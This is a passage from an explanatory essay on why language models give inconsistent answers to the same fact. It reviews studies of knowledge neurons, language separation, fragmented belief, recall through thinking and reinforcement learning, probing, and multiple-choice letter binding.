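In LLaMA3-8b, the damage spread to 30 percent of the other paraphrases for high-overlap facts but only 4 percent for low-overlap facts. The same erasures changed 10 percent of the answers to unrelated questions, although a changed answer is a looser criterion than a wrong one. Overwriting a fact with a new answer instead of erasing it gave a similar contrast, with the new answer carrying over to other wordings 29 percent of the time for high-overlap facts and 8 percent for low-overlap facts.

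Some of this contrast follows from how the groups were defined, because when two paraphrases share few knowledge neurons, erasing one set leaves most of the other untouched. The experiment does add evidence that the neurons affect the output, but the effect is modest. In LLaMA3-8b, about two-thirds of the erasures failed to disrupt even the wording that the neurons came from. In those cases, whatever lets the model answer that wording must also exist outside the erased neurons.

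Two further erasures on LLaMA3-8b's low-overlap facts make the picture more complicated. In one, the researchers erased every neuron that they had found for any paraphrase. In the other, they looked for neurons that were active across all the paraphrases, using the formula

score = 0.7 × mean activation − 0.3 × standard deviation.

The second term lowers the score of neurons whose activity varies with the wording. A neuron with activations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 would score 0.42, while one with activations of 0.9, 0 and 0 would score 0.08. Perplexity, in the last column below, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large increase is a sign of general damage.

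| Neurons erased | Same wording fails | Other wordings fail | Unrelated answers changed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for one paraphrase | 34% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Found for any paraphrase | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Active across all paraphrases | 34% | 30% | 12% | 9% |

Erasing every neuron disrupted more paraphrases, but it damaged the rest of the model so much that the result is weak evidence about any one fact. The last row is more informative because erasing the steadily active neurons did only slight damage elsewhere. It made 30 percent of the other paraphrases fail, about the same share as for high-overlap facts.

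Chen and colleagues present this as a better way to edit facts and as support for their own account. But it is also evidence against the fact being stored in completely separate places. If each wording had its own independent copy of the fact, changing a small set of neurons should not disrupt all the copies at once. The different wordings seem to share some neurons, and each also seems to use some of its own.

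Their account includes a retrieval step. When they weakened the attention connections that were most active for a given paraphrase, the activity of that paraphrase's knowledge neurons fell, but the neurons for other paraphrases hardly changed. They conclude that attention selects which neurons are used to answer a given question. If so, an error could be a storage failure, in which the selected neurons hold a faulty version of the fact, or a retrieval failure, in which attention selects the wrong neurons when the right ones are available.

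### Models trained on two invented languages

Outsiders do not know which facts appeared in which forms in the training data of a finished model such as LLaMA3-8b. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on text they generated with a program. The four kinds of fact were an imaginary person's birth city, birth year, death city and death year. Each "language" was a set of sentence templates made of randomly chosen words. In one language, "Luke Dunn hat Aust meet V from Wh Edmonton" means that Luke Dunn was born in Edmonton.

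The two languages had no template words in common by default, but people, cities and years had the same names in both. Between 0 and 30 percent of the facts, depending on the experiment, appeared in the training text in both languages. The rest appeared in only one language, and in only some of its templates. The researchers then tested each of these facts with that language's unused templates and with the other language's templates.

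The models answered over 99 percent of the questions correctly in the language they had learned the fact in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent. "Edmonton" is the right answer in both languages, so the models could not have failed at translation as Llama-3.2-3B did. The low scores must come from how the models stored or retrieved the facts.

Even 40 percent is far better than guessing, since there were 100 possible cities and either 20 or 30 possible years. The separation in the weaker models must therefore have been partial. It depended on the kind of fact in one model, which named every year correctly in the other language but not every city.

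#### Measuring separation

Blum and colleagues studied how the models represented a fact by comparing residual stream vectors from different sentences, taken at the last word before the answer. In models that transferred facts well, sentences with the same answer had similar vectors in both languages. In models that transferred facts poorly, the similarity between vectors early in training depended mainly on whether the sentences were in the same language rather than on the fact they expressed. This separation by language was clearest in the lowest layers.

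The language unification score puts a number on this. For each fact that appears in both languages, it compares the similarity of the vectors between languages with their similarity within one language:

unification score = average of (similarity between languages ÷ similarity within a language).

If two sentences about Luke Dunn's birthplace have a similarity of 0.9 when in the same language and 0.45 when in different languages, that fact contributes 0.5. A value near 1 means the language makes little difference. An untrained model also scores about 1, because it has not yet learned to tell the languages apart, so the score is informative only once a model has begun to learn the facts.

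Across training runs, the correlation between the unification score and accuracy in the other language was 0.97. The researchers also calculated a version of the score from gradients, which describe how training on each sentence would change the model's parameters. This version is more directly related to storage, because training on two sentences with similar gradients would change much the same parameters. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.94.

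#### Why a model separates its languages

Blum and colleagues propose that separation depends on two properties of the training text. A language is informative if recognising it helps the model predict the answer. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so a model that has not yet learned where anyone was born can improve its predictions by using the language of the sentence. A language is extractable if it is easy to recognise, as Greek is from its alphabet. When both conditions hold, the model learns to distinguish the languages before it learns the individual facts, and it then develops separate representations of those facts in each language.

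They tested informativeness by adding new facts to a dataset in two ways. Suppose 60 people born in Bern appear in the first language and 40 in the second. The balanced version would add 20 more such people to the second language, so a person's language is no longer a clue to the city. The imbalanced version would add the 20 people to the first language, which makes language a better clue. Models trained on imbalanced data consistently had the lowest accuracy across languages. Balancing the data helped even when no fact appeared in both languages.

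The test of extractability varied how the models read the text. By default, each word was a single token, so almost any word outside the names identified the language. In a second set-up, the models read one character at a time, with all the templates in lower case, and had to combine many characters to recognise a language. Accuracy across languages was highest in this set-up. A third set-up also used characters but put one language's templates in capitals, which made the languages easy to distinguish again, and accuracy across languages fell. This last comparison is especially well controlled because the two character-based set-ups differed only in the capitals.

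Giving the models more templates also improved transfer. Ten times as many facts did not, and neither did ten times as much training.

The experiments give strong evidence that these properties of the text affect whether facts transfer, but less direct evidence that separate representations block the transfer. The researchers changed the training data, which altered both the representations and the accuracy. They did not, for example, patch a vector from one language into the other to see whether the model would then answer correctly. The proportion of facts that appeared in both languages also correlated strongly with accuracy, so part of the correlation between the unification score and accuracy may reflect that common cause.

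It is also unclear whether the failures come from separate storage or from failed retrieval. A model that learned Luke Dunn's birthplace in only one language has one version of the fact, which it does not retrieve in the other language, and no second, faulty version. Poor transfer is what we would expect from separate storage, but Blum and colleagues did not try the hints or worked examples that could have revealed a retrieval failure.

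#### From 2 million parameters to billions

Most of these models had about 2 million parameters and six layers. Versions ten times smaller and ten times larger behaved much the same, but the largest was still about 400 times smaller than LLaMA3-8b. There are only two invented languages, with no grammar and no related words, and every name has the same spelling in both. Blum and colleagues argue that their main findings don't depend on these simplifications. The shared spelling probably makes transfer easier than it is between English and Chinese, where "Ottawa" and "Canada" are written completely differently in each language. But a large model is trained on many texts that contain both languages side by side, such as translations and dictionaries, which could help it connect the two.

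The best evidence that the findings carry over is the pattern of transfer between real languages, such as the advantage of a shared script in ECLeKTic. Blum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they split about 2,000 translated sentences in each language into tokens and calculated the share of tokens that the language has in common with English. The correlation between this share and the model's consistency across the two languages averaged 0.69 over the four models, with a range of 0.43 to 0.85.

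When they broke the results down by the language a fact came from, shared vocabulary accounted for 69 percent of the variation in accuracy for German or Spanish, 33 percent for English, and almost none for Japanese or Chinese. Languages that share vocabulary may also share readers, writers and subject matter, so the correlation does not show that vocabulary itself is responsible. Shared vocabulary is also measured the same way in both directions between two languages, so it cannot explain asymmetries like the one for Hindi in ECLeKTic. Blum and colleagues leave these asymmetries to future work.

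In large models, separate storage is most plausible for facts that appear mainly in one language and do not transfer to another language with a different script. It is a less likely explanation for LLaMA2's answer of "Toronto", because "Ottawa" appeared in the model's middle layers.

### Whether there is one thing the model knows

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, goes further. He told MIT Technology Review, for its *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue, that when a model contradicts itself, there may be no single belief behind its answers. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compares the model to a book that names pizza as the best food on one page and pasta on another,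 where it would be a mistake to ask which one the book really believes.

Accounts of the experiment differ. Jeffrey, in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, says it compared the true sentence "bananas are yellow" with the false sentence "bananas are red". That would be a finding about how a model handles truth and falsehood, whereas The Decoder describes two ways of using the same fact. Anthropic does not appear to have published a technical account, so it is hard to judge how many facts the finding covers or how thoroughly the researchers tested the lack of a connection.

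If The Decoder's version is right, it could help explain why models that answer an open question correctly may fail the corresponding true-or-false question. However, a model could have two mechanisms without storing the fact twice. Judging the sentence about bananas is a different task from naming their colour, because the model has to process a colour already in the prompt and produce a verdict, but both tasks could use the same information about bananas.

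The book comparison also overstates the evidence. Separate pages cannot influence each other, but some models that Blum and colleagues trained transferred every fact from one language to the other. How unified a model's knowledge is seems to vary by model and by fact.

Philosophers have developed a way to describe a person's contradictory behaviour without having to decide what that person really believes. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, start by comparing an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but someone who has a number and wants the name can find it at once in the second book and would have to read through hundreds of pages of the first. The example shows that information can be available for one purpose but not for another.

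Elga and Rayo apply the same idea to memory. In their example, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. We should expect him to answer both questions if he believes that Beatrice lives there, and neither if he doesn't. Elga and Rayo conclude that any accurate description of his mind has to include the conditions under which the information is available to him. They set these out in an "access table", which lists each condition beside the information available in it.

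The invented model in the earlier table of capitals would have an access table like this:

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Question in English about Canada's capital | The capital is Ottawa |
| Question in Chinese about Canada's capital | The capital is Toronto |

This is closer to another of their examples than to Jack's. A witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups, but just as confidently helps an artist draw a fat face with no beard. Calling her uncertain would be wrong, since she never hesitates. Saying that she believes both things is accurate but incomplete, because the same would be true of a second witness who picked out beardless men and described bearded ones. An access table distinguishes the two witnesses.

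The table describes what information is available and when, but does not specify how the mind makes it available. Elga and Rayo stress that its rows are not parts of the mind. A model with the table above might hold two versions of the fact, or one version that Chinese questions fail to retrieve. The phone book is a single store that is easy to use for one purpose and hard to use for another. Batson could therefore be right that a model's answers do not express one underlying belief, even if the model stores each fact only once.

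A person can also give contradictory answers without their mind being just a collection of pages. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga argue that rational people should often reason in ways that make their states of mind more unified, though they cannot be expected to see every logical consequence of what they know. A book cannot make its own contents more unified. A language model might be able to do so by thinking, but thinking did not reliably make the Qwen 3 models' answers more stable.

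An access table must divide conditions neither too finely nor too coarsely. A table with a separate row for every possible wording would list a model's answers without explaining them, and a table with one row for all English questions could not describe a model whose answers change between paraphrases. Elga and Rayo think we should ascribe a belief to someone who shows enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily expect from a person who holds it. They reject the rule that a person believes something if the information is available in at least one condition.

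A fact needs only one favourable condition to count as encoded, which is enough for knowledge only under the rule that Elga and Rayo reject. GPT-4.1 answered about a quarter of the SimpleQA questions correctly with some wordings but not others. By their standard, there may be no simple answer to whether the model knows those facts.

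## The view that the fact is stored but not always found

When Jack can't remember who lives in 23-H, mentioning Beatrice Ogden is enough to remind him without telling him the answer, because he already has the information. If language models fail in the same way, researchers should be able to draw out a missing answer without supplying it, by adding context to the question, letting the model reason before it answers, or training it on other facts. They have had some success with each of these methods. It is harder to show that the model retrieved a stored fact rather than guessing the answer or working it out from something else.

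### Ten questions about each fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The "empty shelves" in the title are facts that a model never stored, and the "lost keys" are failures to access facts that it did store. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the facts and wrote ten questions about each. The researchers discarded a fact if a web search turned up more than one possible answer to any of its questions.

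One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| Task | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia passage about the band, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Contextual question | The same passage, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
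| Direct question, in two wordings | Only a question about which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with them | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice, in four versions | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

In each pair of wordings, one stayed close to Wikipedia's text and the other was conversational. Every model answered every question eight times with random sampling, and another model marked the answers. The grade for a question is

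grade = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers),

which leaves out refusals and answers too vague to mark. Calderon and colleagues then used two definitions:

- A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the passage. It has to answer these without thinking.
- A model knows a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers tested this with and without thinking.

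Together, the definitions sort facts into five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the last profile, the model may have deduced or guessed the answer, or the two encoding tasks may have missed a stored fact. The researchers left out the remaining combination, a fact that a model knows without thinking but does not encode, which accounted for less than 0.5 percent of cases.

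| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma3-12b | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemma3-4b | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma3-1b | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

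Frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They encoded but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of all the facts without thinking, and 11 to 12 percent with thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the best models is now recalling facts rather than storing them. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, so the high encoding rates may not hold for more obscure material. GPT-4.1 encoded 95.6 percent of these facts, but it answered only about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording.

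The researchers' figures show that recall improved with size in the Gemma models. Of the facts that each model encoded, the share that it knew without thinking rose from 6 percent for the smallest model to 24, 37 and 47 percent for the larger ones. Recall failures still became more common, because the larger models encoded many more facts. The researchers nevertheless conclude from these models that making a model larger adds to what it stores without necessarily improving its recall.

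Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited fifth, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones without thinking, a gap of 21 points.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74.0 percent. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B and ask for A. In multiple choice, however, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both kinds.

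### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

It is much easier to pass one of two tests than all four of another set. Suppose that a model passes any question about any fact 90 percent of the time, independently of its other results, and that the Wikipedia passage makes no difference. It would encode

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, or 99 percent of the facts,

but know only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66, or 66 percent.

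The 33-point gap is about the same as the gap between the 95 percent of facts that GPT-5 encoded and the 62 percent that it could recall without thinking.

Random sampling can widen the measured gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows. If a model has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly each time, it will get more than half of eight answers right only 59 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, it would be scored as encoding 84 percent of the facts and knowing 12 percent. Calderon and colleagues checked that eight answers per question gave stable overall percentages, but that check doesn't show how many individual facts were this close to the pass mark.

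The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much harder it is to recall a fact than to reproduce it in context. The failures behind it can still be real, because a model may complete the passage correctly and then get a direct question about the same fact wrong. But many of the facts counted as "not known" are ones the model can easily produce. The figures for GPT-5 imply that it passed both direct questions or both reverse questions for about 92 percent of the facts it encoded, and all four questions for about 65 percent. So it could reliably answer in one direction for nearly four-fifths of the encoded facts counted as not known.

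The contrast between rare and popular facts is also less informative than it looks. If a model passed 96 percent of individual questions about popular facts and 89 percent of those about rare ones, it would pass all four questions for 85 percent of popular facts and 63 percent of rare ones, almost exactly Gemini-3-Pro's results. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99.8 percent of popular facts and 98.8 percent of rare ones. A difference of 7 points on individual questions would become a gap of about 22 points in knowing and 1 point in encoding. The results are still evidence that models do worse on rare facts, but the larger gap in knowing does not show that the trouble must lie in recall.

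The comparison between direct and reverse questions is unaffected, because a model has to pass two wordings in both cases. The difference also remained when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place.

The multiple-choice result still holds for the same reason, but its interpretation is open to doubt. Calderon and colleagues take it as evidence that the models have learned the link between the two names in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them. However, when "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which is the direction it learned from Wikipedia. It could then recognise the right answer to a reverse question without having stored any link from Paterson to the band.

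The leading models' encoding rates also remained high when the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99. These rates measure what models can reproduce in context, and a passage of around 100 words might help a strong model deduce a fact it has not stored. However, the researchers chose answers that should be hard to guess from the passage, and the smallest Gemma model scored only 14 percent.

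#### Why the study found no effect of wording

Calderon and colleagues compared close-to-Wikipedia wordings with conversational ones in 104 statistical tests, covering all 13 models with and without thinking, and found no significant difference in performance. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording often changed individual answers. The two results are compatible because Calderon and colleagues' tests compared only the number of facts a model got right with each wording, and that number can stay the same when individual answers change.

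Gains and losses can therefore cancel out, as they did in the invented table of capitals. If a model got 100 of the 2,150 facts right only with the first wording and another 100 only with the second, the test would show no difference, even though the wording determined whether the model was right on 9 percent of the facts. The result shows only that neither style of wording was reliably harder overall.

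### Recovering facts through thinking

A recall failure in WikiProfile isn't necessarily a retrieval failure. It could be an output effect, or something closer to separate storage if the Wikipedia passage triggers memorised text that the model can't use to answer an ordinary question. Letting the model think before it answers is a further test, because thinking adds no outside information. If a right answer appears only with thinking, the model must have stored it, deduced it from other stored facts, or guessed it.

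In models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but did not know without it, compared with only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that they had not encoded. The gains were largest where recall had been weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. These comparisons use the same four questions with and without thinking, so the unequal definitions can't explain the gains.

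To test for guessing, Calderon and colleagues looked at how consistently the models were right. If thinking only made answers more varied, a model would be more likely to give the right answer at least once in the eight attempts, but it would not give it consistently. In most of the models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, thinking also increased the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time. But Gemma models that the researchers simply told to reason before answering became more likely to get at least one answer right and less likely to be right consistently, so much of their apparent recovery may have been guessing.

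The contrast between encoded and unencoded facts is meant to rule out deduction, but it is weaker evidence. Many of the encoded facts that a model did not know were near misses, and thinking only had to correct the answers in one direction. Facts that the model couldn't produce even when given the passage were much harder. The figures also include facts that became known with thinking but don't subtract those that became unknown, so they overstate the net benefit.

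#### Meaningless text and related facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking switched on or off. They asked the models 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions about simple relations follow fixed sentence patterns.

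The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. Thinking consistently raised it for all three models, with up to 100 samples per question, and in one case nearly doubled it. The gain does not seem to come from breaking complicated questions into steps, since about 90 percent of the SimpleQA questions needed only one fact, and the models gained no more from thinking on complex questions than on simple ones.

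A high pass@100 can include lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a year. In one example, Gemini-2.5-Flash said an engineer was inducted into a hall of fame in 2019 when it answered without thinking, and in 2018, the correct year, when it answered with thinking. A model with only a rough idea of the date would soon guess 2018 by chance. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk on EntityQuestions by choosing relations with many possible answers. They also found that single answers were more accurate with thinking.

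Next, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. With its real thinking, the model scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent. Most of the improvement in single answers therefore did not depend on the content of the thinking. Including the sentence only once helped less, so switching to thinking mode does not fully explain the improvement. The researchers conclude that the extra tokens give the model more computation in which to find the answer. On SimpleQA, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

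The content of the thinking made more difference when the model had many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as context with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, clearly more than meaningless text of similar length did. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name without thinking, but the right one when it had a list of the first nine.

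This is what we would expect from retrieval failure, since related facts help the model recall a missing one, much as a mention of Beatrice Ogden helps Jack. However, to avoid giving away the answer, the researchers removed only the statements that linked it to the question, not every mention of it, so in some cases the model may have picked a name from the list.

Recalling related facts can also mislead a model when some of them are false. On SimpleQA, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right 41.4 percent of the time when every fact in its thinking was correct, and 26.4 percent of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. This may be one reason thinking did not reliably make the Qwen 3 models more consistent across paraphrases.

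Models may also use thinking poorly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four models trained to think did not do their best thinking on factual questions by default, though they needed no instruction to think step by step on mathematics. Further training that rewarded right answers improved their recall.

### Recovering facts through reinforcement learning

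Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used such rewards to improve a model's recall without reasoning before it answers. In their reinforcement learning, the model gives several answers to each training question, and a larger model marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The only right answers the model sees during training are ones it produced itself.

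The table shows accuracy before and after training, on questions the models had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

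The models could have learned the test facts during training, so Yang and colleagues removed test questions that a language model judged to be about the same fact as a similar training question. Training the models directly on the right answers to the same questions helped far less than reinforcement learning, and left Llama at 29.5 percent on Natural Questions, slightly below where it started. The gains from reinforcement learning also carried over from one benchmark to another, except when SimpleQA was involved.

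#### Which answers the training recovered

Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question and counted how many were right. They then looked at the Natural Questions items that the model had got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token. Training corrected about 52 percent of these errors where 9 to 16 samples had been right, and about 84 percent where at least 65 had been right. The more often the model could already produce the right answer, the more likely training was to make it the model's normal response.

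Even when none of the 128 samples had been right, training corrected 6 to 13 percent of the errors. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of these corrections, because an answer the model could easily guess should have appeared at least once in 128 samples. A model may therefore have stored a fact even if it never produces it in a large number of samples.

After training, one or two samples were often as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 had been before. With 256 samples, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. Some of the original models' correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but we would expect these results if training mainly made existing answers more probable. That explanation is also consistent with the failure of training on SimpleQA, where the models were right so rarely at the start that there was little to reward.

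Questions that the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts were the most useful for training. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, but training on them alone produced, on average, 83 percent of the improvement from training on all the data. In separate runs, an equally large set of questions that the model could sometimes answer produced 70 percent, and a set that it could usually answer produced 31 percent. During training, the model eventually produced correct answers to some of the hardest questions, and the rewards then made those answers more common.

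Better recall may not explain all of the improvement. The reward is the same for a refusal and a wrong answer, so a model that sometimes declined to answer would learn to guess. It could also learn how detailed an answer must be for the marking model to mark it correct. Transfer between benchmarks makes it less likely that the models merely learned habits specific to one question set, but general habits, such as answering every question, would transfer too.

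If much of the improvement is in recall, it is hard to argue that the facts were missing, because training on other questions could not have supplied them. Random sampling is not a sufficient explanation either. Taking the most common of 32 answers sampled from the model before reinforcement learning barely improved accuracy, so in most cases the right answer was present but was not the one the model gave most often. These results fit retrieval failure well, but reinforcement learning changes the whole model, so it could instead have repaired a later stage where right answers were being lost. Distinguishing the two requires tracing failed recall through the model's layers.

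### Answers that a probe ranks correctly

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model has stored but doesn't express, by comparing the model's own ranking of possible answers with a probe's. They define knowledge of a fact by the ranking:

knowledge = pairs with the right answer ranked higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

Suppose the candidate answers for Canada's capital are "Ottawa", "the city of Ottawa", "Toronto", "Montreal" and "Vancouver". Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. If the only mistake is ranking "Toronto" above "the city of Ottawa", the score is 5/6, or about 0.83, where 1 is perfect knowledge.

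The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the right answer if it was not among them. They then ranked the candidates in four ways. Three rankings used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth used a linear probe trained to recognise right answers from the model's internal activity as it processed the question and a candidate.

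The probe ranked answers better than any of the output measures in all three models. Its average relative advantage was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

Whether the 9 percent is better than chance depends on how many distinct wrong answers were ranked alongside the right one. A random ranking would put the right answer first about 1 percent of the time if there were 100 wrong answers, and about 9 percent of the time if there were ten.

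#### Whether the probe reads the fact or supplies it

A probe is a trained model, so some of the knowledge it appears to find may come from its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures this by comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a second probe trained on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, indicates how much of the first probe's success reflects the language model's representations.

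The probe in *Inside-Out* was a linear classifier trained on roughly 2,000 questions about facts other than those it was tested on. Learning who wrote one book does not reveal who wrote another, so any information specific to a test question had to come from the language model, not from the probe.

The probe was trained on labeled answers to questions about the same four relations as the test, so it could learn what right answers to such questions tend to look like. The model's output probabilities had no comparable training. Some of the 40 percent may therefore reflect the benefit of training the probe to judge answers, rather than knowledge that the model was failing to express.

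Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give reason for caution. They asked a small Qwen model whether 1,200 logical conclusions were valid, and it answered yes every time, though half were not. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them almost as well, at 0.89. Most of the information the probe found was therefore also in the output scores, but a strong bias towards "yes" kept it from changing the answer. This kind of bias can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

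Their other finding is more of a problem. When models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text predicted whether an answer was right at least as well as a probe did. A probe trained on answers to factual questions could pick up similar clues, such as names of a certain length or style being right more often. Training a classifier on the same examples, using only the text of the question and answer, would show how much such clues contribute to the probe's accuracy.

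Even if the probe reads stored knowledge, its task is easier than the model's. The model has to produce an author's name from the question, while the probe only has to assess a name it is given. As with the reverse questions in multiple choice, supplying the right answer may help the model retrieve a link that it could not retrieve from the question alone. The model's probability of replying "True" is therefore the fairest of the three output measures to compare with the probe, because the model is also given a candidate name.

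Gekhman and colleagues define full knowledge of a fact as an average over all paraphrases of the question, but they used only one wording of each question to limit computation. Their results therefore concern answers that a model fails to give when a question is worded one way. If a probe ranked the right answer equally high across wordings while the model's own answer changed, that would be much stronger evidence that the stored fact had stayed the same.

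## The view that the answer is lost in the output

Llama-3.2-3B sometimes found the right answer but failed to translate it correctly. A model can also identify the right option in a multiple-choice question but output the wrong letter, and random sampling can select an answer other than the model's most probable one. If most inconsistency has causes like these, it reveals little about how models store facts.

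### From an option to a letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce that option's letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) devised a task that tests only the second step. A typical prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow among four options. Every model they tested could name the colour when there were no options, so a model that chose the wrong letter must have failed to match the colour to its letter.

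Many of these models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, scored at or near 100 percent on the colour task but did much worse on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. Trouble with letters therefore explains few of their benchmark errors, but it can explain nearly all the errors of a model that hasn't yet learned the format. One Olmo model went from near chance to near 100 percent on the colour task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Before that, its score on any test of this kind would have been almost useless as a measure of its knowledge.

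To find where the letter comes from, Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching on questions the models answered correctly. They reordered the options so the right answer had a different letter, then copied the vector at the last token from one version of the prompt into the other. In a 32-layer Olmo model, copying the vector from layer 24 was enough to switch the letter, and a single attention head was responsible. Later layers made the chosen letter more probable. Attention updates separated it from the other letters, while MLP updates raised all four about equally.

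When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo model at first favoured A, B, C and D, even though those labels were not in the prompt. It switched to the correct label only at layer 29. The researchers suggest that layer 24 carries the position of the correct option and layer 29 carries its label.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the model's choice earlier in the prompt. They trained probes on school science questions to predict which option Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-8B would choose. The probes could read the choice from the middle layers as soon as the model had processed the last option. They then reassigned the letters without moving the options. At the end of the options, the probe could still identify the position of the chosen option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, it could identify the letter but no longer the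 position. The models seem to choose an option first and find its letter later.

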